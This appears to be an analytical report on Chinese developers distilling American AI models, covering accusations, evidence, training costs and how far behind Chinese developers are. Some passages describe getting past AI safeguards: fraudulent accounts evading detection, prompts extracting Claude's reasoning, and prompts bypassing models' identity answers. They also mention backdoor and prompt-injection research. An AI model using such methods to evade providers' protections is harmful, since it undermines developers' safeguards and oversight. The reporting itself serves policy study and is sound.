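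Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, argue that the student must also gain new knowledge. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a teacher's solutions to problems that the model could already solve at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%, but with hundreds of attempts it could solve no more problems than before. A similar model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while the original model solved at most 56.7%.

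These two students differed in more than knowledge. Kim and colleagues used at most 30,000 solutions, from a different teacher, so the other student's larger amount of data could explain part of the result. They also tested only small models and only mathematics. Still, both papers suggest that a strong teacher can take a student beyond what it would find through its own practice. If so, access to American models would be valuable even to a developer with good researchers.

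Long tasks are harder to teach by example. A teacher's record shows how the teacher completed a task, but a student that makes an early mistake can end up in a situation the record never covered. A student that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Practice through reinforcement learning teaches it to notice a mistake and try something else. Epoch AI therefore expects followers to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, along with the environments and computing systems to run it. DeepSeek says that more reinforcement learning would substantially improve its distilled models.

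A follower must also build much of its model on its own. Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot copy a whole model. The student model still needs good pre-training and, for hard reasoning, enough parameters. Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, but their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and neither model made meaningful progress on the AIME math test.

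Some Chinese executives worry that distillation will keep their companies in second place. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use it to improve its models. LatePost, a Chinese technology blog, paraphrased him as saying that distillation could help a company keep closing the gap but would make it hard to move ahead. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it had ruled out distillation. The company can tolerate this more easily than its smaller rivals because it has other sources of income.

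### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would give a follower the whole capability at once, including the skills that distillation transfers poorly. It could run the model, modify it and build on it without repeating the research. The files for a leading model probably take up several terabytes, according to Toner, which makes them difficult but not impossible to steal unnoticed.

The cases Toner describes involved other kinds of information. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company developed its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google employee, of stealing confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. The OpenAI and Mercor break-ins show that the companies are vulnerable,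 but Toner does not say who was behind them, so they are not evidence that China benefited.

A stolen secret is useful only to someone who can act on it. A chip design has limited value without an advanced factory, and a training method still requires compute. Stolen weights are more dangerous because most of the expensive work is already done. American companies have little reason to steal weights from the leading Chinese developers, since most of those developers publish theirs.

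### How capabilities spread within China

Those open-weight releases let one company's gains spread to the others. If a Chinese developer distills an American model and publishes the result, its domestic competitors can distill that model without opening an account with the American company. They can start on the day of release and generate as many answers as their chips allow. The weights also give them the model's full output probabilities, which a paid interface withholds. Hu's team, which included researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trained an Alibaba model on text generated by a DeepSeek model, but did not use the probabilities.

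Each round of distillation passes on only part of what the previous model could do, unless the developer adds its own training. Cutting off one distiller does not protect a capability that is already in a published model, but blocking access to the original American model would leave all distillers with less to copy.

American models' answers also spread without anyone trying to distill a model. People post them online, and developers collect them along with the rest of the web. DeepSeek says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books to pre-train V3, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. American developers can collect Chinese models' answers in the same way as these become more common online.

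Chinese open-weight models help some American companies too. DeepSeek trained two of Meta's Llama models on examples from R1 and released them, and the larger one scored 70.0% on AIME 2024. An American start-up can also build on a Chinese model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The leading US developers gain less because their own models usually produce better training examples, but they can still study new methods that Chinese developers publish.

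## What shows that Chinese developers train on US models?

Researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities have published papers about training models on American models' answers, so there is little doubt that it happens. The dispute is over whether leading Chinese developers also do it covertly, on a vast scale and through fake accounts. Most of the evidence that they do comes from OpenAI, Google and above all Anthropic, which compete with the companies they accuse.

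### What the American companies reported

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On February 12, 2026, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. It also said it had detected new ways to get around its defenses, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

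Google found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. Unlike OpenAI, it did not say who was responsible.

The most detailed claims come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. Its first figures, published in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), were more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's reply) by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it accused seven companies. The table compares the two sets of figures.

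| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
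| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, four-fifths of them Alibaba's. The counts cover different periods, so comparing the companies' totals is not a fair ranking. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one covered by the September figure, so the two figures can't be added. If both are accurate, at least 122 million of Alibaba's exchanges came in the eight weeks after June 5. Alibaba may have increased its use of Claude, or Anthropic may have become better at recognizing it.

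### How Anthropic identified the companies

In February Anthropic gave its reasons for each accusation and expressed high confidence in all three. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers there through request metadata. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems.

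Several separate clues like these are hard to explain as coincidence. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so readers have to trust that it interpreted them correctly.

In September Anthropic again claimed high confidence but explained itself less. Thousands of the accounts it attributes to Alibaba used the same instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning, which let Anthropic treat them as a single operation, according to the Brazilian news report *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (Exame, 2026). The shared instruction is good evidence of a coordinated campaign, but not of who ran it. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because Chinese companies often use the same resellers, so Anthropic must have had some difficulty separating one company's traffic from another's.

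Those resellers have many other customers. Uren describes a gray market that sells American AI services to professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China, so heavy use of Claude there doesn't prove distillation. Anthropic looks for repetition, such as tens of thousands of variations on a single prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill. Few ordinary customers would have a reason to do that.

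The most incriminating details are about how the companies used Claude. SenseTime, a Chinese company long known for facial recognition, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu used Claude to clean up the reasoning it had collected and to score training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved answers for training. If Anthropic's account is accurate, these cases show companies training on Claude's answers, which message counts alone can't establish.

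Anthropic described the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models and did not repeat the White House's July claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3. The only attempt on Fable it recounted was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. White House officials may have had other information, but Anthropic had good reason to mention a successful campaign against its best public model if it knew of one.

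Other Americans have made similar accusations. In written testimony to the House select committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood listed xAI among the companies that had complained of distillation. The FBI and two other agencies named six Chinese developers in September. These accounts are not entirely independent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The agencies may also have relied partly on the companies' records.

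### What Chinese papers and insiders reveal

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. The Straits Times ran it as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They trained a large Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers reported that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents to help train a smaller model for the same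 task.

These accounts come from the people who did the work, so they don't depend on a competitor's word. The Alibaba paper is especially useful because it shows the developer of Qwen training Qwen models on OpenAI's answers. Alibaba published the paper, which suggests its researchers considered the practice normal. But these examples involve experiments or small models, and none of them shows the use of fake accounts. They also don't show how much a flagship model such as K3 relied on answers from American models, which a company would probably keep private.

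*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. In one, researchers at Xidian University, working with a police counterterrorism laboratory, had an early OpenAI model answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand. In another, members of a military unit used GPT-3.5's outputs to train small models that summarized computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 did. Because Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, the papers reviewed mostly concern American models from 2023 and 2024.

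Some of Cheung's other claims are less secure, because the papers cited for them seem, judging by their titles, to be about other subjects. Cheung says that researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China tried to hide distillation attacks from detection, but the cited paper is about a different kind of attack, planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together. The paper cited for another university's distillation of Claude is about prompt injection in military command systems. Some of the footnotes may be mixed up. Overall, Cheung concludes fairly cautiously that distillation's role in Chinese AI is important but "not decisive".

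Remarks by Chinese researchers also suggest that distillation is common. Wang Xiang of Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer, Zhang Chi, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread, according to CNAS. ByteDance's founder implied the same when he blamed his company's slower progress on its decision not to distill. These people have no obvious reason to help American companies make their case, though Wang's "shortcuts" could refer to something other than distillation.

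Chinese developers have also asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection of training data begins, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters. They probably asked because some of them are close to that line.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

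### Do Chinese models resemble American ones?

A model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's habits, including the name it uses for itself. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested this in 2025. They used prompts designed to get past each model's trained answers about its identity, then scored how readily its answers pointed to a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. According to Cheung, these two and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus scored at or near the top of the team's scale of suspicion.

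The results do not show how the models came to resemble American ones. V3 could have learned to misidentify its maker from the OpenAI answers that DeepSeek found in its web data. The tested models were also at least a year older than K3, so the results are weak evidence of how Moonshot trained K3.

A watermark would be better evidence. A developer can make its model favor certain words according to a secret rule, which leaves a statistical pattern that ordinary writing lacks. Another model trained on enough of this text may reproduce the pattern. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. To judge this claim, outsiders would need to see how strong the patterns were and whether they could have come from text on the open web.

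### Denials and the law

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations over K3 in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the United States had no "actual evidence" and no legal basis for its threats of sanctions, and argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. This objection is reasonable against the claim about Fable but much weaker against the claims about Opus models, some of which had been on sale for months before K3 came out.

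The ministry also said that many American companies distill Chinese models. CSET, the Georgetown research center, points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies distilled American models while defending the practice as common in both countries. Chinese officials took a softer line in talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

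Alibaba had not commented on Anthropic's June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered it for the Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold China back. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned by copying other models' answers, although Mahmood told Congress that the company created R1 through a distillation attack.

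Anthropic had a large financial stake in the matter. Before it went public, investors wanted to know how well it could defend its lead against Chinese competitors (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). Accusations of theft help the company argue for government protection, but they also give investors reason to think others can copy its product, so not all of its incentives favored exaggeration.

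SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because it had trained Claude on text taken from the internet. Anthropic replied that distillation is legitimate when a developer follows the rules attached to a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Anthropic's own conduct affects how much sympathy it deserves, but not whether its account of the Chinese campaigns is true.

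Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using a model's answers to develop a competing model, but these terms are private contracts that are hard to enforce in China. Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University whose work Cheung summarizes, considers them practically unenforceable. Han also argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, not the capabilities that distillation copies. US export controls also did not cover unauthorized distillation when Osmonbekov wrote in June.

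Anthropic says resellers opened accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, which would be fraud no matter what the buyers did with Claude's answers. It also thinks Chinese companies probably violated privacy laws by sending their customers' data to Claude.

### Why the number of messages doesn't show the benefit

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, which would make the total 23 to 62 times as large. A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, although CNAS, which cites both estimates, says that even a third would exceed it "by orders of magnitude".

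If the three companies' exchanges were equally long on average, MiniMax collected roughly 120 to 310 billion tokens and Moonshot 30 to 80 billion. DeepSeek collected only 1.4 to 3.6 billion, less than it used to fine-tune R1.

The September figure of about 190 million exchanges would come to very roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens at the same rate. The amount of useful training text was almost certainly much smaller. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it already had. Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own research, and Moonshot may have saved only some of the customer requests it passed on. In long programming tasks, each new request usually repeats the earlier conversation, so a token count can include the same text many times. Developers also discard wrong or repetitive answers.

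But even a small number of exchanges can be valuable. Hu and colleagues greatly raised a model's mathematics score with only 920 solutions from R1. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning as part of the February campaign. A grade only a few words long can determine what a model learns from a much longer attempt.

CNAS argues that Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it did not benefit them. That is probably right, but the benefit need not be large, because access is cheap. Chinese users pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price on the gray market, according to Uren. Some resellers secretly substitute weaker models, so a company may not get answers from the American model it paid for. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese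 companies collected, but it gave no results that others could check.

To measure the benefit directly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the American answers and once without, changing nothing else. According to CNAS, outsiders lack the original model, the developer's other training data, and the distilled answers, which are spread across several American providers. Even with all of these, they would need training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The result might not apply for long, because developers keep finding new uses for stronger models. For example, a grader that helps with tasks of 10,000 tokens may have a very different effect on tasks of 10 million.

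Such an experiment would also not show what the company would have done without answers from American models. It might have bought more data from human experts, spent more on reinforcement learning, or trained on the answers of another Chinese model. The benefit of distillation is the improvement over whichever of these it would have chosen, which is probably smaller than the improvement over doing nothing. The Chinese developers could best make this comparison, but they would have little reason to publish evidence that they depended on Claude.

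## How much cheaper is it to follow than to lead?

A developer that follows can probably reach a given level of capability with several times less compute than the leader needed. Claims of larger savings usually mix up the cost of the final training run, the cost of the research behind it, and the price users pay. The final training run produces the model that a company releases, while the research includes failed experiments, trial runs and models that are never released. The price depends partly on the cost of running the model, but also on competition and on how much profit or loss the company will accept.

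### The $6 million training run

DeepSeek's reputation for cheap AI rests largely on the $5.576 million training cost it reported for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Almost all of the cost was for pre-training.

The number is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training a model like V3 would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, based on general formulas for how compute grows with model size and data. Final training runs can be cheap in the US too. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a much smaller open American model that was trained in 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at the same rental rate.

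But DeepSeek spent far more than $5.6 million to create V3. The company says the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data. It counts only chip rent, so it also excludes salaries. Nor does it include the cost of training an early R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

A fairer comparison is between the compute used in each model's final training run. Epoch AI estimates that R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many, 4 × 10²⁵. At V3's cost per operation, R1 would have cost roughly $7 million and o1 roughly $70 million. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

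The table lists other figures for final runs. They cover different things, so they don't show which company trains most cheaply.

| Model | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | $5.6 million | The whole final run |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | $0.53 million | Reinforcement learning only |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | $4.6 million | Unclear, and not an official figure |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | about $16 million | Pre-training only, estimated from V3's costs |

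The MiniMax figure, from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), covers three weeks' use of 512 chips but not the cost of developing the model that MiniMax started from. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the figure for Kimi K2 Thinking was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2 ‘Isn't Official’*).

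The estimate for V4 Pro uses a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters active for each token × training tokens

V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many. The dollar figure would be wrong if DeepSeek's chips or efficiency had changed much since V3.

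It also leaves out post-training, which has become much more elaborate. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's post-training at only $10,000. For Kimi K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and then distilled them into one. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) for training and testing, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot's announcement of K3 doesn't give a training cost, but the cost was probably far above $6 million.

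### Research and failed experiments

A leading company doesn't know in advance which ideas will work, so it has to pay for many that fail. A follower that knows roughly what the leader did can skip some of this trial and error.

Followers could save a lot because final training runs take a small share of research budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that share for OpenAI and two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. The last column shows how much each company spent on other research compute for every dollar spent on final runs.

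| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

A company that could repeat OpenAI's final training runs without any of the other work would save about 90% of the compute budget. The two Chinese companies fell far short of that saving because they still used most of their compute to run experiments, produce training data and do other research.

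MiniMax's higher share is what one would expect from a follower, but it may instead come from the company's Hailuo video models. Without them, the share falls to about 12%, close to those of the other two companies. That figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu could remove the video models' final runs but not the research behind them. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

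The shares are also an imperfect test of how much following saves. A company that learns a method from a rival might spend the money it saves on its own experiments, which would leave its share unchanged. Total spending is more revealing in one way, since OpenAI spent 14 times as much as the two Chinese companies combined. But OpenAI also had better models and far more money, so following can explain only part of that difference.

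Some of the saving comes from lower pay, an advantage a Chinese company would have even if it led the field. Epoch AI puts typical pay for junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Export controls, however, raise the cost of following. Chinese AI chips perform worse than American ones, and their software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A company that can't get American chips may therefore have to pay more for the same training run.

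### What distillation saves

Anson Ho of Epoch AI looked for evidence of how much compute distillation saves, and found three rough indications.

The first comes from the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Ho compared them with the pre-training that models would otherwise need to reach the same scores. Distillation reduced the compute needed severalfold for the science questions in GPQA Diamond and at least a hundredfold for the mathematics test MATH. Ho is wary of relying on particular tests because the savings differ so widely between these two. A developer that wants only a good math model can save a lot of compute, but a general-purpose model needs many other skills.

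Olmo 3 is a better guide to general ability. Ho says it beat the best open models of its size on a range of tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, which by the rule of thumb above means about a sixth of the compute. Its developers also improved other parts of the training, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in compute.

OpenAI's "mini" models suggest a similar saving. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the large models OpenAI distilled them from. When people compared GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini by their answers alone, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. However, the small models do much worse on some tests, and OpenAI had full access to the larger models when distilling them, which a Chinese competitor would not have.

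Ho tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If a follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation made that compute four times as effective, the follower would still need 2.5 times as much compute to match the leader. The savings Ho cites are in different units (pre-training compute, tokens and parameters), so the factor of four is only an illustration.

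The answers themselves are cheap. DeepSeek's R1 examples contained 4.3 billion tokens, and buying that much text from Claude Opus 5 at $25 per million tokens would cost about $110,000. At the same price, the 120 to 310 billion tokens that MiniMax may have exchanged with Claude would cost at most $3 million to $8 million, compared with MiniMax's research and training budget of $141 million. Gray-market discounts would lower these costs further.

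Cheap distillation doesn't guarantee a large benefit. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert says most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. He thinks distillation can help a company catch up much faster in a particular area, but he calls the likely effect of the campaigns Anthropic described very mixed.

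### How much of the saving comes from waiting

Training methods, data and software improve every year, so a given capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. A developer that reaches the same capability seven months after the leader needs less compute to do so, even if it never uses the leader's model.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the yearly factor had reached about four.

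A recent Chinese claim fits this range. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot's new design and training methods use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Moonshot measured this itself, and its methods may draw partly on American ideas.

If the compute needed halves every h months, a developer that waits t months needs 2^(t/h) times less compute. A seven-month wait would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.8, or between 1.4 and 2.6 across the range of halving times. DeepSeek released V3 seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which Epoch assumes was the basis for o1. Waiting could therefore explain a factor of about two in the tenfold difference between R1 and o1, leaving a factor of four to seven for other causes.

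Copying is only one of the causes of the tenfold difference. DeepSeek also saved compute by designing V3 to use a small fraction of its parameters for each token and training it with lower-precision arithmetic. The guess for o1 could also be too high. Multiplying the tenfold difference by Ho's estimate for distillation would count some of the same savings twice.

In practice, waiting and copying overlap. Training becomes cheaper partly because developers publish their methods, and a follower in another country depends on those publications more than the company that invented the methods does. Some improvements help most at very large scale, so they benefit companies with more compute. General progress alone doesn't help a follower overtake the leader, because the leader can use the same improvements to build a better model.

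### What customers pay

Chinese models are usually cheaper to use, but how much cheaper varies widely. The table shows mid-August 2026 prices for the text a model writes, including its reasoning. The prices come from Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*, NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026), the K3 announcement and Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*.

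| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $25 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | $3.96 (peak), $1.98 (off-peak) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | $1.32 (peak), $0.66 (off-peak) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $1.20 |

DeepSeek charges more from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, so American customers who work ordinary office hours pay the lower, off-peak price. At that price, DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs 4% as much as Fable 5. But the two models are not equally capable, and smaller American models can also be very cheap. OpenAI's Luna, for example, costs less than DeepSeek's V4 Flash does at peak hours.

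Customers ultimately care about the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how much text the model reads and writes. For V4 Pro at peak prices, *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) uses this formula:

cost in dollars = (1.32 × input tokens + 3.96 × output tokens) ÷ 1,000,000

A task in which an AI agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $0.34 with V4 Pro, $0.90 with K3, $1.50 with Opus 5 and $3.00 with Fable 5, ignoring discounts for text the model has already processed. V4 Pro's output price is only 16% of Opus 5's, but the task costs 23% as much because reading accounts for most of the cost. V4 Pro would lose its price advantage over Opus 5 if it needed more than about four attempts, or four times as many tokens, to finish the task.

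Moonshot's own results for K3 compare costs based on the tokens actually used. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, K3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at half the cost, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. On Moonshot's private programming test, K3 scored four points below Fable 5 and cost 38% as much. K3's token prices are 30% of Fable 5's, so it probably used about a quarter more tokens. K3 is still clearly cheaper on these tests, but a company can choose tests that suit its model.

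### Why the Chinese models are cheaper

The prices partly reflect real efficiency. DeepSeek says that with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth as much memory to store earlier text. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, twice as many as V4 Pro, which helps explain why it costs more. Scarce chips encouraged this work. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company had to focus on "fundamental research and efficiency" because it couldn't simply add compute, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

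Subsidy probably explains some of the lowest prices. Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2026 by announcing a "permanent" 75% discount on V4. V4 Pro's output price of $0.87 lasted only until August 16. The discount implies an original price of $3.48, and the new peak-hour price of $3.96 is about 14% above that, so the fourfold increase mostly reversed a temporary cut. DeepSeek was also raising money and preparing to go public, and low prices may have helped it attract customers first. According to Global Times, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that DeepSeek sets prices to recover its costs. Without detailed accounts, outsiders can't tell whether $0.87 was enough to cover them.

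Open-weight models provide a better test of running costs. Eight of the firms selling access to Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash charged less than Zhipu did. They had little reason to subsidize another company's model, although some may have accepted losses to win customers. Their prices suggest that the model is cheap to run, but don't show what it cost to develop, because these firms didn't pay to train it.

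Scarce chips may also be pushing up Chinese developers' prices. DeepSeek said it introduced peak prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", which makes sense if it can't serve everyone at busy times. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's release because it lacked compute.

American companies may simply be earning larger margins. A company with one of the best models can charge well above the cost of running it and use the difference to pay for research, while a follower has to offer a discount. American prices began to fall in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, and Anthropic priced Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 and canceled a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Global Times, which has an interest in stressing China's influence, attributes the cuts to Chinese competition and cites similar reporting by the Financial Times. If competition was the cause,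 followers reduce the income that leading companies can spend on their next models, even when they take nothing from the current ones.

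## How far behind would China be without US advances to learn from?

The dispute over pacing is about months, so the compute that Chinese developers save by following US advances matters mainly for the time it gains them. In the best-known estimate, the Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind without distillation, roughly twice their actual lag.

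### The Institute for Progress estimate

ChinaTalk describes three steps in IFP's reasoning:

1. The leading US developers have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. IFP drew here on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with training smaller models on R1's answers.

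Simple arithmetic on these figures shows what they imply. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each gives a lead of 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Winning back 6.5 months is then like gaining two doublings, or four times as much compute. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same equivalence, comparing the effect of distillation to four times as many chips. In general:

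lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(US compute ÷ Chinese compute)

A fourfold boost from distillation turns a 16-to-1 disadvantage into an effective 4-to-1 disadvantage, for which the formula gives 6.5 months.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI separately concluded that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but not tenfold. By the formula, a threefold saving would be worth 5.2 months and a sixfold saving 8.4 months, so IFP's figure is well within his range. But both estimates rely on the same R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

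### How well does the estimate hold up?

Subtracting IFP's 6.5-month estimate for distillation from its 13-month figure leaves 6.5 months, exactly the lag 80,000 Hours reports for Chinese models. If IFP based its estimate only on experiments, this match is good evidence for its model. If IFP also adjusted the estimate to fit the observed lag, the 6.5 months attributed to distillation are just the part of the gap that compute doesn't explain. They would then also include the effects of published ideas, cheaper data, China's own efficiency gains and any measurement errors. ChinaTalk's description suggests that IFP relied only on experiments, but doesn't settle the question.

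The size of this unexplained part depends heavily on the compute ratio, and published ratios vary widely. RAND put the US share of total compute at 77% and China's at 12% in 2025. A Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites found 74% and 14% for high-end AI compute. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a ratio of five. The table applies the formula to these ratios and to Parrack's two, then subtracts the average seven-month lag that Epoch AI observed.

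| What the ratio compares | US advantage | Lead from compute alone | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers (IFP) | 16 | 13 months | 6 months |
| US and China (Parrack) | 9 | 10.3 months | 3.3 months |
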